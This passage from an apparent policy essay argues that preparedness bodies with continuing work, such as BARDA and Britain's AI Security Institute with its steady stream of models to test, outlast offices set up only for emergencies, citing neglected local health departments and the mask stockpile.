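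The parts of the 2005 programme that lasted had work to do between scares. BARDA has a legal charter and buys products against many threats, and the companies it pays have a strong reason to defend its budget, which was $1.1 billion in 2026. Local health departments had no such allies, and inflation and staff losses eroded their preparations without many voters noticing. Britain's AI Security Institute is better placed than those departments were, because developers keep releasing models for it to test. An office set up only to respond to an AI emergency would probably be neglected between scares, as the mask stockpile was.
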